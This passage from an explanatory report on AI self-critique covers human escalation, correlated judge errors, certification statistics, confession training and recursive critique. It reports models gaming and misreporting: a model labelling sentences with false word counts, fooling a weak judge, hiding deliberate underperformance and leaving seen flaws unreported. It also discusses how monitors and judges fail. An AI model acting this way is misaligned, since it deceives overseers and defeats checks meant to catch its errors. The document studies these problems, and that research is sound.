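| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful ones | 89.3 | 71.3 |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful ones after seeing its evidence | 91.3 | 84.5 |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the cases it was unsure about, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds gave the best results.

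Escalation still missed just over half of the AI's errors. The figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, but only 111 of them were among the 280 that people checked. The AI was more confident about the other 125. Some of these may be like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which a model repeats every time it is asked.

The result also depended on what people were shown. When Jain and colleagues showed them the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people became more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they were shown only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

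Once the raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A critique is therefore safer when it points reviewers to something they can check than when it gives them a conclusion, but overseers need to keep testing whether it helps at all.

### Certifying that work is safe

Gemma's approvals would be a poor basis for certification even on trivia, since 18% of the answers it approves are wrong.

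As with the earlier example verifier, the benefit of repeated approvals depends on how independent they are. If Gemma's verdicts on the same answer were fully independent, requiring ten approvals would reduce the share of wrong answers among those approved from 18% to less than 1%, but would also reject almost a fifth of the right answers.

But suppose that half of Gemma's wrong answers come from false beliefs, and that it approves these every time. If it approves the other wrong answers 36% of the time, it still approves 68% of its wrong answers overall. About 17% of the answers it approved ten times would be wrong, hardly fewer than after one approval, because the extra checks catch only the errors that Gemma sometimes rejects.

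Asking several different models helps, but less than asking the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on whether one statement follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Human readers also disagree on many of these questions, so the judges' errors could overlap more or less when they check code or mathematics.

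A common formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

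Certification also requires evidence about how often the critic misses flaws. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, researchers would need it to catch every one of about 300 independent examples of known flaws. These examples would have to resemble the flaws that might occur in real use. Researchers may have few real examples of rare and serious failures.

### When a model sees a flaw and does not report it

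The calculations so far treat a missed flaw as one the model could not detect. A model might also recognise a flaw but leave it out of its report because its training has rewarded appearing to succeed. Better error detection would not solve that problem. Saunders and colleagues raised a milder version of this problem when they suggested that models may detect flaws they do not put into words.

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models more likely to report their own failures. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer (OpenAI, *How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

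A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that has cheated can therefore keep any reward it got for the answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

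On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's description suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. In that case, the model left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

A model could also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward for the answer. If a false denial would fool the confession's judge half the time, admitting to the cheating earns more reward for the confession whenever the judge accepts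 a true admission more than half the time. A true admission should be easy to verify because the judge knows where to look.

The researchers tested this argument by having a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly every case where it had failed to comply. This is encouraging, but an admission about word counts is easy to verify. If the misbehaviour were better hidden and the judge almost always believed denials, the model would earn little or no extra reward for confessing.

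Later results also suggest that confession training improves models' willingness to confess more than their ability to. Barak and colleagues found that trained models were more likely to state clearly that misbehaviour had made them fail an objective, rather than just express uncertainty. But on a test of deliberate underperformance, the training seemed to make confessions worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. Across the earlier tests, most missing confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

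A confession may also omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal such problems. Barak and colleagues found that monitoring this reasoning often worked better than monitoring confessions, though they note that some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions.

Barak and colleagues suggest that confessions benefit from access to the internal activity that produced the answer. If so, confessions work best in the original conversation. But Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work less accurately there than in a new conversation. Overseers could use both by asking the model in the original conversation to confess how it produced the work, and asking it in a new conversation to judge the work's quality. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about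 another model's.

### The case for relying on self-critique

Self-critique can help in practice because people cannot check everything. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. McAleese and colleagues also say that critics will keep improving while human intelligence will not. Even a critic that misses most flaws can be useful if nobody would otherwise have checked the work.

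However, the same improvements make models' mistakes harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues expect Codex's writing and reviewing abilities to improve together, so they watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage or that Codex is learning to evade it. They have no direct way to measure this. They also warn that programmers may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Self-critique could reduce safety overall if people stop doing checks that would have caught what the critic missed.

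Overseers can partly address the problem by moving the work to a new conversation and by using a judge from another model family, though the two models will still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36–0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

Tools can give a model information it lacks. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole project and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. A formal proof checker is even more reliable, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement captures what they wanted, and many safety requirements, such as not misleading users, are hard to state formally.

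Overseers can also check the critic. Shao and colleagues, who trained a second verifier to detect invented flaws, observe that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Checking the critic's reports can help catch false objections, but it doesn't reveal flaws that the critic never reports.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such checks become easier with each level of critique. On school mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when answering alone, 83% when judging two other people's answers, and 91% when judging two critiques of those answers. Much of this gain came from combining several people's work, since a majority vote of five separate answers was right 82% of the time.

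The extra level of critique added less when people judged a model's work. On harder mathematics questions, people answering alone were right 44% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B was right 63% of the time. People reached 69% by judging the model's answers and 70% by judging its critiques, but fell to 66% when they added another level. The model's own accuracy hardly changed when it judged its answers and then its critiques. People could therefore supervise work they could not do as well themselves, but most of the benefit came from the first level of checking.
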